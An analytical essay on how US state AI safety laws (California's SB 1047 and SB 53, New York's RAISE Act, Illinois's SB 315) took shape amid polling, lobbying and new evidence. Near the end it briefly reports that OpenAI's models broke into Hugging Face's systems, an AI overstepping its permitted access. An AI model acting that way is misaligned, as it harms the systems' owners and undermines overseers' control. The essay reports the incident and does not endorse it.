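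There is some reason to think the case is typical, since the same few companies will oppose many frontier AI bills, most voters still have other priorities, and California's budget will still depend on technology. But SB 1047 was also unusual because it would have set "a de facto national standard", according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Companies therefore had more reason to fight it than most state laws. The veto is also a poor sample because people study it for how bitter the fight was, while bills that companies quietly accept, or that die in committee, attract far less attention. Any general rule drawn from the 2024 veto also has to account for the safety law that the same governor signed a year later.

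## Did support have a delayed effect?

Exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois enacted one that went further in July 2026. California added two laws on outside checks of AI systems in September 2026. If majority support for AI safety rules influences policy slowly, the timing and content of these laws should reflect it.

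### How SB 53 became law

The three academics Newsom turned to when he vetoed SB 1047 led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law would protect employees who raise concerns and outside researchers who test models. Reviewers of the draft came from both sides of the fight over SB 1047, including Yoshua Bengio and Ion Stoica.

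Newsom had asked for evidence, and in 2024 he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Bommasani and colleagues answered that governments can also act on sound predictions, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous harm. They also described new evidence since the veto, much of it from the companies' own tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had warned that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon give significant help with major cyberattacks.

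Public opinion was a small part of the argument. The report's introduction calls opinion "divided" and cites a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of Californians felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent felt optimistic or excited. But that survey measured feelings about the technology, and someone excited about AI may still want companies to test it.

Senator Wiener did not wait for the final report. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). He then rewrote the bill to follow the group's recommendations, and later amendments cut it back "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Among other changes, the amendments:

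- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million a year to $500 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- let companies keep risk assessments of their internal models from the public, with confidential summaries for the state

The working group had called third-party evaluation a key instrument, so its advice does not explain why the audits were dropped. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th. His announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), noted that the state was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, the same figure he had used to open his veto message.

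### What returned from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | written before training and published with redactions | a published framework, with redactions, that the company must follow |
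| Dangerous models | no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | no ban, but large developers publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Liability for harm | a duty of reasonable care, which the Attorney General could enforce in court | nothing new |
| Ability to shut a model down | required | not required |
| Independent audits | every year | not required |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
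| Whistleblower protection | employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | employees whose work concerns severe risks |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | planned | planned |

SB 53 brought back SB 1047's published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections in weaker forms. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the yearly audits, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among the old bill's most controversial parts. Senator Scott Wiener confirmed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from his office, that SB 53 created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

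SB 53 is stricter about when a developer can be fined. The final SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat, while under SB 53 a large developer can be fined if it breaks its own published safety plan, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is closer to what voters told AIPI in August 2024, when 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before a disaster. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Companies also write the plans themselves and can change them if they publish a justification within 30 days.

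The law did little to address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. It kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test, so a small company that trained a dangerous model would have even fewer duties.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the bill would formalize what many frontier labs already did. It also argued that, without a law, labs might weaken their safety programs to compete.

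OpenAI did not join the registered opponents. In OpenAI's letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, since the state may accept federal rules as a substitute, but only if they are at least as strict as SB 53.

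The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups still opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress objected that a threshold based on computing costs could miss smaller models that posed real risks, as Newsom had argued a year earlier.

Lab employees were less visible than in 2024. The Senate's list of supporters includes the AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, but no group of current lab staff. Employees had less reason to organize, since no frontier lab was publicly fighting the bill.

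SB 53 included about half of what 77 percent of Californians had backed in that summer's Carnegie survey. It requires companies to explain how they would prevent harm but sets no standard for their tests.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

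A month earlier, Beacon Research had found that 84 percent of 1,002 registered New York voters supported the bill and 8 percent opposed it. Matthew Shelter (2025), who heads the firm, published the results as sponsored content and urged legislators to act. He wrote that the bill would make companies test for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. His description closely resembles the one-sided wording that David Binder Research used in California. If Beacon's question was similar, probably far fewer than 84 percent of voters would have supported the bill after hearing both sides.

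Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee AI. They lost the release ban and a rule that would have covered companies based on their computing costs instead of their revenue. A startup that spends billions of investors' money on training but sells little could therefore escape most of the law.

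Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed the agreed amendments, which also reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. After the rewrite, Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, called alignment with California "a positive step". OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the signed law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A network of political committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

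New York is a useful comparison because Hochul, unlike Newsom, could run for another term and would face voters in November 2026. In Shelter's poll, 64 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill. That may have encouraged her to sign some version of it. But the final law dropped the bill's central requirement, which voters had supported, that companies act on dangerous test results, and mostly made companies publish their plans.

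### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It has the same core as the California and New York laws, including published safety plans and incident reports. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must also hire independent auditors every year, a requirement that California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that Illinois also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

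The trade groups opposed the audits. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes a TechNet representative who objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill. The House still passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

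Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill before it passed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit they accepted is fairly modest. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Nobody has to judge whether the plan is good enough or the model is safe, so a company with a vague plan could pass easily. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a lab could do everything it had promised and still release something risky.

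Massachusetts, another Democratic state, was debating its own AI safety legislation that month. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 82 percent of voters thought unregulated AI tools were likely to create serious risks, such as large cyberattacks. Most also wanted Massachusetts to lead instead of waiting for other governments, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Opinion in Illinois may have been similar, but a poll in one state is only a rough guide to opinion in another.

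### California keeps verification voluntary

Two months after Illinois required audits, Newsom signed two laws that help create a market for them. Under SB 813, a state agency will give official status to independent verification organizations, which assess whether AI systems meet safety criteria. These organizations must show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 does not require any developer to have its systems verified.

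The polls they cite suggest that voters would have accepted more. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a group that promotes these verification organizations, 67 percent of Americans viewed the idea positively. Few people can have known what a verification organization was before Fathom described one, so that figure is a poor measure of public demand. Quinnipiac's 86 percent support for mandatory standards is better evidence that voters did not insist on keeping safety checks voluntary.

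Voluntary verification could still change what companies do, because insurers or large customers might refuse to deal with a developer that had not passed. But a lab that expects a bad result can decline to be assessed. More than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before Newsom signed the two laws, but they asked the federal government for help and did not address either bill.

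### Attempts to override the states

Congress came close to blocking all these laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In a poll of 1,022 voters that month, 59 percent opposed the ban, and Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was campaigning against the ban. It also reported that 81 percent agreed that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but such wording tends to encourage agreement, so the 59 percent figure is more believable. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

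President Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to win in court.

A poll that month by the advocacy group Demand Progress found that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose any bill that overrode state AI laws (Demand Progress, *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*). Common Dreams reported that 61 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of independents in the same poll said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed such a bill. As with AIPI's similar question in 2024, these answers probably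 overstate how many people would change their vote.

Congress has since considered national safety rules. A draft bill in June 2026 proposed federal licenses for organizations that would assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require such assessments every six months. The assessments would check whether a company was reducing catastrophic risks, a harder test than the Illinois audit. Both bills were still proposals when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed them in the autumn of 2026. The state measures remain law, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

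### Did opinion work slowly?

Voters wanted AI safety rules in 2024 and several states had them by 2026, so support may have had a delayed effect. But support alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, because it changed little between the two decisions. In July 2024, AIPI found that 74 percent of Californians wanted safety measures for advanced AI. The Carnegie figure a year later was 77 percent, though on a different question.

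Slow pressure from voters is also a poor explanation for the content of the laws. If officials had been catching up with the public, the laws should have become stronger before they were signed. Instead, New York's law lost its release ban and California's lost its audits, although polls had found majorities for strict enforcement.

A more modest version is easier to defend. Public opinion may have made it politically risky to have no AI law at all, while people who were paying closer attention decided the details. Most voters never learn what an AI law requires, but some may notice whether their state has one. Newsom promised further action in his SB 1047 veto message, and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it. Both later presented their states as leaders on AI safety, which politicians would be less likely to do if the subject were unpopular.

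### Did the companies decide the terms?

Industry influence explains those details much better. California's legislature weakened SB 53 to answer opponents' objections, and New York then copied most of the result. Anthropic said that SB 53 matched what labs already did. None of the three states imposed liability, a release ban or a shutdown requirement on the companies that had helped defeat SB 1047.

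Illinois is the hardest case for this explanation, because legislators there required the audits that California had removed, even though the trade groups still opposed them. One reply is that the trade groups' opposition mattered less than the support of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits. Labs that already invite outside evaluators lose little when the law makes their competitors do the same.

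That reply is only partly convincing. It risks treating any law that passes as one the industry could accept, and it doesn't explain why companies became willing to accept more regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks. In April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that their state, with California and New York, could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". By then Congress had failed to act, and each new state law had made the next one easier for companies to accept. With laws already in place in two large states, OpenAI had good reason to want other states' laws to match.

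Geography may matter too. No frontier lab is headquartered in Illinois, so its legislators had less reason than Newsom to fear losing jobs and tax revenue. The same concern could explain why California, which has the most to lose, still left verification voluntary in 2026.

### Did events change everyone's mind?

New evidence of danger could have influenced voters, politicians and companies at the same time. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, argued that AI's risks were no longer theoretical. He cited an attack on a water utility that involved AI and Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The timing fits, because Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and Pritzker signed the bill in July.

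Events explain California's choices less well. The evidence in the working group's report was stronger than anything Newsom had in 2024, yet SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047. On 3 September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the sponsors of all three state laws called such behavior a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Six days later, Newsom signed SB 813, which included no duty to use the new verifiers. Politicians can also cite events to support laws they already wanted. Wiener, for example, had proposed stricter rules in 2024, before any of these incidents.

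The three explanations are most plausible in combination. Public support made some kind of law attractive, new evidence made the risks harder to dismiss, and companies had the most influence over what the laws required. A popular bill that every frontier lab opposed would be a better test. The obvious candidate is a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but Newsom vetoed California's in 2024 and Hochul negotiated the removal of New York's in 2025.
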